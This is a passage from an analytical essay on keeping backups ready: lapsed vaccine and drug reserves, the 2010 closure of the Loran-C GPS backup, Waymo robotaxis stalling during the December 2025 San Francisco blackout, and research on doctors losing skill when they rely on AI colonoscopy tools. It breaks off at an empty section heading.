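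Supplies for one disease can help with another if someone maintains them. The United States had bought more than 20 million doses of a modern smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox. Nearly all had expired by the time mpox spread in 2022, and only about 2,400 doses were in the country that May. The government owned enough bulk vaccine for millions more, but it was in Denmark, and putting it into vials took months. Planners had chosen a useful vaccine but gave too little attention to replacing expired doses and preparing the bulk supply for use.

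Governments can also buy supplies that are useful in many emergencies. Respirators work against most airborne diseases, and hospitals always need saline and antibiotics. ASPR began filling a reserve of drug ingredients at the end of 2025, according to its *Strengthening America’s Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026). Ingredients usually keep longer than finished medicines and cost less, but only a working factory can turn them into pills or injections. Factories that can switch between vaccines are more flexible still, and so is a fund like Finland's, which kept ships running in a different kind of emergency from the one its planners had expected. But in the first weeks of a pandemic there may be nothing safe to buy with the money, as the Finnish agency discovered.

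## Loran-C, the GPS backup the United States switched off

American officials deliberately closed Loran-C, a radio navigation system, whereas they let their stock of masks run down without ever deciding to give it up. Loran-C still worked, but satellites did the same job better, and paying for both looked wasteful.

### How satellites and ground stations fix a position

The Global Positioning System (GPS) consists of about 30 American satellites that carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It needs three satellites to find its position and a fourth to correct its own clock, because a clock error of a millionth of a second puts every distance out by 300 metres. The correction also gives the receiver an accurate time, and phone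 networks, power grids and stock exchanges use GPS mainly as a clock.

Loran, short for long-range navigation, dates from the Second World War. Its ground stations use tall masts to send radio pulses on a fixed schedule, and a receiver compares when they arrive. If one station's pulse arrives 100 microseconds ahead of another's, after allowing for the schedule, the receiver is 30 kilometres closer to that station than to the other. All the places where this is true lie on a curve. Another pair of stations gives a second curve, and the receiver is where the two cross. Loran-C could be wrong by a few hundred metres, largely because land slows the signals by varying amounts. An improved version, eLoran, can't measure height, but it corrects for these delays and can cut the error to about 20 metres near a harbour.

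GPS signals travel 20,000 kilometres and are very faint when they arrive. A small transmitter nearby can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that receivers calculate a false position (spoofing). A severe solar storm could disrupt GPS and its European, Russian and Chinese counterparts together. Loran signals are much stronger and use a far lower frequency, so jamming them over a wide area takes a large antenna and a lot of power. But Loran depends on a few dozen ground stations, which bad weather or saboteurs could disable. Few events would disable both systems, as long as the Loran stations do not set their clocks by GPS.

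### The decision to close Loran-C

GAO concluded in 1978 that GPS would make Loran-C unnecessary by the early 1990s and warned against investing more in the older system. By the 2000s, so many people relied on GPS that officials asked whether it needed a backup. They commissioned an independent team led by Bradford Parkinson, the chief architect of GPS. Panbo's *eLoran, dead on arrival?* quotes the team's unanimous recommendation that the government complete eLoran and commit to it as the national backup for 20 years. Officials had this advice by 2007, and in February 2008 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) endorsed eLoran as a backup. The Coast Guard, which ran the stations, had already upgraded 19 of the 24, according to Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009).

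A year later, the new administration's budget proposed closing Loran-C as obsolete. DHS expected this to save $36 million in the first year and $190 million over five years. A pilots' association calculated that keeping the system would cost each taxpayer about 28 cents a year, *Flying* reported. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) argued that DHS's savings estimate left out the cost of demolishing the stations and cleaning up the sites.

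The administration had a reasonable case for shutting down Loran-C. Few ships and aircraft still used it, and the Coast Guard pointed out that it was not designed as a backup for GPS. Hardly any eLoran receivers were on sale. Manufacturers would not build them until the government committed to the system, and without receivers its supporters could not easily show its value. Some organisations that needed precise time had kept Loran receivers in case GPS failed, according to AIN's *Loran-C shutdown plan worries Satnav watchers* (2010), but they were a small group.

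Congress allowed the closure on two conditions, set out in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010). The Coast Guard had to certify that closing Loran-C would not make navigation at sea less safe, and DHS had to certify that the country did not need the stations as a backup for GPS. Both did so, although DHS had not finished studying whether the country needed any national backup. The Coast Guard switched off the signal on 8 February 2010.

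Within three months of the shutdown, the Coast Guard had demolished a 1,350-foot mast at Port Clarence, Alaska. Loran specialists retired or moved to other work, although UrsaNav, a company founded by a former Coast Guard officer, retained some of the expertise. In 2014 Congress told the Coast Guard to stop dismantling stations that a future backup might use. In 2018 it made the Department of Transportation responsible for planning a land-based backup for GPS time, but did not provide the money to build one.

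### RAND's case against a new backup

The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from a study for DHS by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability* (Mason, Bonomo and colleagues, 2021) estimated what a loss of GPS would cost 16 groups of civilian users in the United States. The researchers took some figures from earlier studies and calculated others, allowing for users' existing backups and the ways they could adapt.

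For example, they estimated that Chicago has about nine million smartphones. Survey answers suggested that an owner would pay $10.64 a month, or about 35 cents a day, for the services that jamming would remove. A day of jamming across the whole city would therefore cost users $3.2 million. Drivers could still read maps and street signs, and most would be on routes they knew.

The table shows RAND's estimates for a day without GPS anywhere in the country, and how much of each loss eLoran could prevent.

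| Use of GPS | Loss per day | Loss eLoran could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | $42m–$514m | none |
| Container ports | $229m | none |
| Commercial road transport | $141m | none |
| Boats and ships | $126m | $126m |
| Phone maps and similar services | $97m | none |
| Finance and electricity | $18m | $18m |
| All other uses | $132m–$193m | none |
| Total | $785m–$1,318m | $144m |

Farm machinery and port cranes need positions accurate to within a metre, which eLoran can't provide. Recreational boaters would get most of the benefit, but they would have to buy new receivers first. Mason and colleagues note that boaters have always been reluctant to spend money on such equipment.

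A solar storm that disrupted GPS for three days would therefore cause $432 million of damage that eLoran could prevent. Storms that large seem to occur about once a century, so the expected saving is about $4.3 million a year, while Loran-C cost $36 million a year to run. Even if losses in other industries tripled the damage, the saving would be only about $13 million a year. At $432 million per outage, eLoran would break even if such outages happened about once every 12 years.

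Local jamming does much less damage. The researchers calculated that a large attack on Los Angeles would cost $10 million to $11 million a day, and that it would take more than a hundred local attacks in a decade to justify even the cheaper alternatives to GPS. Saboteurs seeking more disruption could also attack the backup's masts.

### Why earlier estimates were higher

The RAND team called its estimates "surprisingly low", but its upper total is at least as high as the figures that alarmed governments. O'Connor and colleagues at RTI International estimated in 2019 that losing GPS for 30 days would cost the United States $1 billion a day. Sadlier and colleagues (2017) estimated that a five-day outage would cost Britain about $1.25 billion a day. The RAND team reached a different conclusion mainly because it expected long outages to be very rare and counted only the losses that a particular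 backup could prevent.

It also disputed some of the earlier assumptions. Some older studies assumed that without GPS, users would lose everything they had gained from it. The newer ones assumed that some industries would do worse than they had before GPS existed, because they had forgotten how to work without it. The British study, for instance, assumed that every road user would be delayed by 18%.

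Real incidents suggest that people cope better than this. North Korea jammed GPS in parts of South Korea for six days in 2016, affecting 1,007 aircraft, 715 ships and 1,786 mobile-phone base stations. Some fishing boats had to turn back, but flights continued and the port of Incheon handled a record amount of cargo that April. Mason and colleagues also cited South Korea's modest spending on backups, $14 million at the time, as a sign that the harm was moderate. That argument has since weakened. South Korea now plans three more eLoran stations because the interference has continued, according to *GPS Backup* (2026) by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for such systems.

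### Whether users will keep their own backups

The low estimates depend on the assumption that every industry will keep its existing backups. In finance, the researchers assumed that smaller firms' backup clocks would work 99% of the time and larger firms' clocks almost always. On that basis, losing GPS would disrupt only $9 million of the industry's daily revenue of about $2.2 billion. If a tenth of the smaller firms had given up their clocks, the figure would be about $100 million, although customers could take much of that business elsewhere.

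Banks have good reason to keep their clocks because they lose business when their systems stop. Other users have less reason to prepare. CISA's *Report on Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Backup and Complementary Capabilities* (2020), which drew on the RAND study, found that few firms would adopt an alternative unless it was free or cheap, it offered something GPS did not, or regulators required it. It concluded that infrastructure that fails without GPS does so because of how its owners designed it, since alternatives are already on sale. Owners would also have to buy receivers before a new signal could help them.

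The same report warns that a government backup could make matters worse. Phone companies install high-quality clocks that keep a network running for days or weeks without GPS. If the government offered them a signal that was almost impossible to jam, they might stop buying the clocks. This is a good argument against building a backup and then leaving users to decide how to respond, but regulators could require companies to be able to keep accurate time for a minimum number of days, using any source.

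Governments can also drop older navigation aids once GPS works well. In 2025 the Coast Guard proposed removing about 350 buoys between Maine and New Jersey, partly because sailors now had GPS and electronic charts. Mason and colleagues had advised keeping proven fallbacks like these.

### What has changed since the RAND study

The researchers argued that spoofing should not influence the decision to build a backup. A receiver can detect a false signal by comparing it with other satellites, motion sensors or a known location, and a designer who ignores those checks would probably ignore a backup signal too. This argument is convincing for a substation, which never moves and can run on its own clock. It is weaker for a ship in a narrow channel, because a captain who knows the GPS position is false still has to find the true one. Other satellite systems may not help, since an attacker can interfere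 with several at once.

Such attacks are now common near conflicts. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea, and the maritime analysis firm Windward blamed interference with GPS. Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026) describes jamming and spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz. The RAND study considered only civilian users on American territory, where nothing comparable has happened. Interference around Denver in January 2022 lasted about 33 hours but caused no accidents. The study's estimate of the risk in the United States may therefore still be about right, but it is a poor guide to the risk in countries closer to a war.

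The researchers also expected that FirstNet, the American emergency services' phone network, would soon give large cities a substitute for GPS, perhaps by using radio beacons from a company called NextNav. This has not happened. FirstNet did adopt a NextNav system, but that system uses air pressure to work out which floor a caller is on and does not replace GPS.

American agencies have since taken small steps. The Department of Transportation awarded about $7 million in 2024 to nine companies to test alternatives to GPS, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, opened an inquiry into such alternatives in March 2025. The Space Force has hired OneWeb to provide positioning from satellites in low orbit, according to RNTF's *Space Force OneWeb Contract Adds GPS Backup* (2026). None of these is a national backup, and a December column in RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home*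 (2026) was still urging the Defense Department to provide one.

### What it costs to rebuild

Britain kept one Loran station, at Anthorn in north-west England, when other European countries closed theirs. It broadcasts time, but receivers can't work out their position from a single station, according to ESA's *Final Presentation of UK Time Distribution (NAVISP EL3-017)*. In November 2025 the government announced £71 million for eLoran. Inside GNSS reports that it plans to add four transmitters, covering the south by 2030 and the whole country from 2032. So even a country that kept a working station and some of its engineers needs about seven years to go from funding to full service. Engineers are also linking Anthorn to the national time laboratory without using satellite navigation, so that a GPS failure can't disable the backup too, according to GPS Daily's *Britain Launches Secure Satellite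 Timing System to Guard Critical Services*.

Because Loran-C would be hard to rebuild, the United States had a reason to wait in 2010, even if it might eventually have closed the system anyway. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of delaying a hard-to-reverse decision until more information arrives. Suppose rebuilding the network would cost $500 million, which is within the broad range Mason and colleagues give for systems covering much of the country. Keeping the stations for another year cost $36 million, so the delay was worth paying for if there was more than a 7% chance that the unfinished DHS study would lead the government to build a backup. Parkinson's team had unanimously recommended one, so the chance was probably higher.

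The argument for keeping Loran-C running gets weaker the longer the wait before a rebuild. Five more years would have cost $180 million, which is worthwhile only if the chance of rebuilding is above 36%. The Coast Guard could have spent less by turning off the signal, which few people used, and keeping the masts, the sites and a few engineers. If that had cost $5 million a year and saved $300 million on a later rebuild, five years of it would have been worthwhile with just over an 8% chance of rebuilding.

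## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over from its software, so its owner has to arrange help from elsewhere. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, did not have enough of that help during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

### How a driverless taxi gets help

When a Waymo car's software is unsure how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote worker. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker advises on the safest action but does not steer the car, and the software normally drives on. If that fails, Waymo sends a roadside crew or a tow truck. Police officers and firefighters can also move a car themselves once Waymo releases the controls.

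Waymo's remote workers are spare capacity, and the company chooses how many to pay for. An ordinary taxi needs a driver whenever it is on the road, but Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). This saves a lot of money, and it works as long as few cars need help at once.

### The evening of 20 December

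A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

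The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported no notable trouble at dark signals in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for remote help rose far above normal and the remote workers fell behind, so some cars stood at intersections until somebody answered. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of it the next day.

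Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Several official accounts misreported this as 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice the number in the area. After more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself, and Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of them. In the other 60 or so cases, someone had to retrieve the car.

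The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. The fire department recorded three incidents of its own:

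- At 2:20 p.m. the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other units.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a unit on its way to another fire. A dispatcher called the company at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Some cars were still on the streets after Waymo suspended the service. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., probably in part because cars without passengers still had to cross the same dark intersections to reach their depots.

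Waymo has a phone line that emergency services can call when one of its cars is in the way. Dispatchers called it 31 times that evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, Waymo told city officials that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on this line. The surge had therefore weakened both the remote help and the phone line meant for cases where remote help was not enough.

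### Why normal staffing was not enough

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and each needs two minutes of help once an hour. That is 1,600 minutes of work an hour, enough for about 27 workers. If each car needs two minutes of help every five minutes during a blackout, the company needs 320 workers.

If it still has only 27, they can answer 13.5 requests a minute between them. Each of the 800 cars then gets an answer about once an hour and spends roughly 54 minutes of that hour waiting. The cars block the road while they wait, so traffic gets worse and other cars may need help too.

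A company can employ more people, but it can also reduce the number of requests or the number of cars:

| Situation (invented numbers) | Cars on the road | Requests from each car | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 800 | one an hour | 27 |
| Blackout | 800 | one every 5 minutes | 320 |
| Blackout, half the cars parked | 400 | one every 5 minutes | 160 |
| Blackout, better software | 800 | one every 30 minutes | 53 |

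Keeping the extra 293 workers on duty around the clock at $15 an hour would cost about $38.5 million a year, and nearly all of them would be idle, like a power station held for peak demand. Parking all 800 cars an hour earlier would cost $32,000 in lost fares if each car takes in $40 an hour. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Parking early would also have made it harder for people to get home, since trains and trams were running a reduced service that evening.

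Sharing workers between cities helps with a local emergency. If the company has 3,000 cars nationwide that normally request help as often as those in San Francisco, it needs 100 workers on an ordinary evening and 393 during the San Francisco blackout. That is about four times the usual number, whereas a team serving only San Francisco would need twelve times its usual number. But if a fault in the shared software made all 3,000 cars request help every five minutes, the company would need 1,200 workers.

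More workers would not help if the cars could not contact them. Axios reported that some outside experts suspected lost mobile-phone coverage had contributed to the delays in December, though Waymo has blamed the number of requests. An earthquake could disable traffic lights and phone masts at the same time. Workers who advise one car at a time are also limited in what they can do. Stanford CIS noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so someone may have had to free particular cars before others could move.

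### Who paid for the backup

Waymo lost fares and paid for its own crews and tow trucks, but the city supplied the rest of the backup without charge. City records show at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved driverless cars, while Waymo knew of two. Conklin (2026), writing on behalf of the state's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, points out that until then California law had not required robotaxi companies to send anyone to the scene.

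This help cost the city very little in wages. A fire crew may need only a few minutes to move a car, and the dispatchers' calls took less than three hours in total. The larger problem is that crews and dispatchers couldn't do other work during that time, on an evening when they were unusually busy. The city's emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more. Most of those calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. The harm to a patient whose ambulance is late can far exceed a dispatcher's hourly pay, and Waymo had no contract with such patients.

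At a hearing held by city supervisors on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised and agreed with officials that the company relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars. The head of the city's emergency department said these workers had become "default roadside assistance", according to KQED. Waymo would not tell supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. It has also claimed that the detailed records of stops it files with the state are confidential, so the city cannot use them to plan for the next emergency.

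Waymo had some warning that its phone line could fail. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called the line five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting effective help. The city's filing says Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. During the December blackout, the mayor had to call Waymo's chief executive.

Letting firefighters move the cars still makes sense, because they are already at the scene and an ambulance can't wait 20 minutes for a company technician. But when their help is free, the company has less reason to pay for its own technicians. Charging the company for each car firefighters move would remove that subsidy and keep the quickest way to clear the road.

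That remedy also depends on the cars having a steering wheel and pedals. SFMTA told the CPUC that emergency workers had used these controls to move many stalled cars, and warned that workers would have to tow vehicles built without them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, already runs vehicles without these controls. Leaving them out makes sense for a car that nobody normally drives, but it removes a backup the city has been using.

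### Waymo's case for better software

Waymo's main defence is that its cars prevent injuries. It told the hearing that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. If human drivers would have had 50 such crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars would have had six. A rule that raised costs enough to shrink the service by a tenth could then lead to four or five more serious crashes. The crash figures do not count harm from a delayed ambulance, but one bad evening would have to cause a lot of harm to outweigh that benefit.

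The company also argues that it has already fixed the problem. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and reduces their requests for confirmation. Staff now get an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, so they can act sooner. Waymo has also trained its emergency phone line staff further. It told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that required new rules.

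For blackouts, the software change is almost certainly a better purchase than hundreds of idle workers. In the invented example, it cuts the number of workers needed from 320 to 53, and it costs little more for 8,000 cars than for 800. But it removes some of the human checking that Waymo once thought prudent, and remote workers who handle fewer requests may get out of practice.

The software helps less with emergencies that its designers did not expect. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the parking area for the city's fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). This time the cars had trouble with crowds and heavy traffic rather than traffic lights, and some stopped in traffic lanes and trapped buses. Waymo replied that it had handled other large events well, including World Cup matches. A company that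 improves its software after each failure will probably have fewer failures, but it still needs a way to clear its cars from the road when a new kind occurs.

### What California required in 2026

Since 1 July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has required robotaxi companies to staff a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a human within 30 seconds. It also requires each car to have a two-way voice link to a remote worker. The 30-second limit addresses the 53 minutes on hold, but a quick answer helps only if the person who picks up can get the car moved.

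The CPUC has done less about the blackout. In January, it questioned companies about the stops. The city asked it to require emergency plans, joint exercises and shared data, with stricter rules for larger fleets. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, covers permits, exemptions, airports and cars without human controls. It has no section on blackouts or remote staffing, although the wider proceeding remains open.

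State legislators went further with Senate Bill 1246. Its April version required at least one remote worker for every three cars and a technician at the scene within 10 minutes, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. By May, the bill required technicians to arrive within 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases, according to a later legislative analysis.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed staffing ratio ignores how often cars request help. The invented example supports this objection, because one worker for every three cars means 267 workers for 800 cars, ten times as many as needed on an ordinary evening and still too few in the blackout. A company would also need the same number of workers even if its software reduced requests. A regulator could instead test whether a company can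 answer within a set time when a large share of its cars request help together, and let the company choose how.

Legislators moved partly in that direction. The version of the bill described in the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) requires enough staff to respond immediately to every incident, but lists no staffing ratio. It leaves the state's motor vehicle department to set reasonable response times for technicians. It also lets the state's police-training commission charge manufacturers for its own costs under the bill, but this would not pay for firefighters' time.

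The governor signed the bill on 30 September, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the requirements for remote and local support take effect in 2028, and that companies can be fined up to $10,000 when a car blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes. The money from these penalties goes to local governments, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office.

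The fines give companies little reason to prepare. Of the three fire department incidents on 20 December, city records clearly show a delay of more than 30 minutes only for the ambulance. A single $10,000 fine would not have justified keeping many spare staff.

Losing permission to operate is a much larger threat. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, lost its permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and it eventually closed, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after problems at construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former federal road-safety adviser, want regulators to use this power earlier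 by requiring companies to show they can handle a large-scale failure before their fleets grow beyond a certain size. Companies would then have to pay for backups before adding more cars.

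## Doctors and pilots who lose practice when machines do the work

Waymo's remote workers stay in practice because they help its cars every day. Many human backups get much less practice. A spare generator that someone tests every month will work about as well in five years as it does now, but a person who stops doing a job gradually gets worse at it. An organisation that wants a human backup has to pay for regular practice as well as wages.

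The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Engineers automate the routine work and leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when it cannot handle a situation. But the routine work kept the operator skilled, and few people can watch a screen attentively for long when almost nothing happens. When the operator has to step in, something has already gone wrong, so the job takes more skill than routine operation did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs human help, may require the most spending on training. The first operators of an automated plant, she warned, rely on skills they learned before it existed, so the plant can seem well protected until they retire.

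Later research supports the basic claim. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites studies finding that unused skills fade, and that mental skills and those requiring accuracy fade faster than physical ones.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI has this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. In randomised trials, AI tools that mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen have raised this rate by about eight percentage points on average.

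Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how doctors performed without AI once they were used to having it. Four Polish centres introduced the same tool in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial. It was then switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

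All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove this fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the doctors' performance explains the whole fall, they missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would once have found them.

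This before-and-after comparison cannot prove that AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

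The rate fell more among the five women doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose 2.9-point drop could easily be chance. The women's drop may partly reflect their high starting rate, because groups that start with unusually high scores often drift back towards the average without any outside cause. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and these matter most for cancer.

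Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, fewer than the same doctors had found without AI a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. But the same pattern would appear if the patients seen in early 2022 had fewer adenomas.

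The doctors were also still doing almost half of their examinations without AI. Three months of reduced practice seems too little to undo decades of skill, so lost attention may explain the decline better than forgetting does. The researchers suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. The cause matters to a hospital planning for an outage because attention might recover within days, while a lost skill needs retraining.

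In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors may move their effort to parts of the examination that the AI does not do. They consider this harmless if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent. They advised hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, which would also give insurers results to check. In a reply published with the letter, three of the study's researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. The journal has since issued a correction to the study, according to Bauer (2026) in *The Institutional Window*.

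### What later studies found

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require laboratory results.

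| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. But the data are also consistent with a fall among the experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. In addition, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

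Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A temporary loss of attention could explain both results. The Polish conditions are closer to an outage, when doctors lose AI during ordinary use and have no time to readjust.

Researchers in Japan followed 53 doctors for three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that those who started with high detection rates kept improving in their work without AI, while the others showed no significant change. Doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a small loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI and doctors' reasoning and classes the Polish result as a signal, meaning a finding from a single study or a weak design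 that still needs testing. That seems fair. Doctors probably do perform worse in some circumstances without an AI they are used to, but nobody knows how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

### How much practice a human backup needs

However much skill workers lose, a firm has to decide how much practice to pay for. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this decision over two periods. It separates an AI system's capability, which is how well it does the job when it works, from its reliability, which is how often it works. The firm chooses its level of engagement, which is the share of work it routes through people even though the AI could do it alone. When the AI is better at the job than the worker, engagement lowers output in the first period but builds skill that the firm may need in the second.

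Let *h* be engagement, π the AI's failure rate, φ the rate at which people learn and γ the rate at which they forget. In each period, a worker's skill grows in proportion to φ*h*π(1 − π) and shrinks in proportion to γ(1 − *h*)(1 − π). Skill stays constant when the two are equal. Cancelling the shared term (1 − π) and solving for *h* gives the threshold

*h* = γ / (φπ + γ)

Suppose φ is 0.5 and γ is 0.05. If the AI fails 10% of the time, people must take part in 50% of the work to keep their skill. If it fails 2% of the time, they must take part in 83%. Improving the AI therefore makes the human backup more expensive to maintain and less necessary.

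This result depends on the assumption that workers learn from a mixture of watching a good system and coping without it when it fails. Under that assumption, learning almost stops when failures become rare. Singh and colleagues also give a general formula that allows for other kinds of learning, which the table applies with the same values of φ and γ. In the middle column, ordinary work alongside the AI teaches as much as failures would if they happened 10% of the time. In the last column, people learn only from ordinary work.

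| AI failure rate | Learning depends on failures | Ordinary work also teaches | Only ordinary work teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 2% | 83% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 49% | 9% |

If people learn even a little from ordinary work, the threshold rises much more slowly, and in the middle column it never passes 50%. An organisation can also give people practice without waiting for the AI to fail, for example by switching it off on some days or using a simulator.

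Estimates for real jobs depend on the rates of learning and forgetting, which researchers have barely measured. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, applied the formula to radiology with a failure rate of 10% and got a threshold of 92%. For software development, with a failure rate of 30%, the threshold was 75%. These figures imply that people forget about as fast as they learn, whereas in the example above they learn ten times as fast as they forget.

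Keeping a worker's skill constant can lose a firm more correct tasks than it saves. Suppose the AI gets 95 tasks in 100 right, a worker gets 75 right, and the two together get 85 right. If the AI stops working for 10% of tasks and the worker takes part in 50% of the rest, the firm loses about 4.5 correct tasks in every 100 while the AI is working. The worker completes 7.5 during failures, so the firm comes out ahead if the skill would otherwise disappear. If the AI stops working for only 2% of tasks and the worker takes part in 83% of the rest, the firm loses about 8.2 correct tasks and the worker completes only 1.5. Keeping the skill is then worthwhile only if a task completed during a failure is worth more than five times as much as an ordinary one.

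Practice at a hospital or a water plant could easily be worth that much to the public, but the firm in the model ignores losses that fall on others and can stop paying for practice too early.

Gan and Gan study people who check for errors alongside an automated checker, where human skill is useful even while the machine works. A better checker makes that skill less valuable day to day, so the organisation spends less on it. In their illustration, an organisation with a good checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for an organisation with a poorer one. But the first organisation gives its people no routine practice, and when the checker fails they catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% for the second organisation's people.

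Retraining closes most of this gap within ten periods, but the errors that people missed in the meantime may already have done damage. Because of the delay, an organisation also has to start with more skill than it needs. The extra is 37% if training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose a tenth of their skill each period. Out-of-practice staff can partly make up for lost skill by flagging anything that looks doubtful. In the same illustration, they then catch 50.6% of errors, but false alarms rise from 5% to 20%. That suits a job where someone can quickly recheck a false alarm.

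### Workers who take their skills elsewhere

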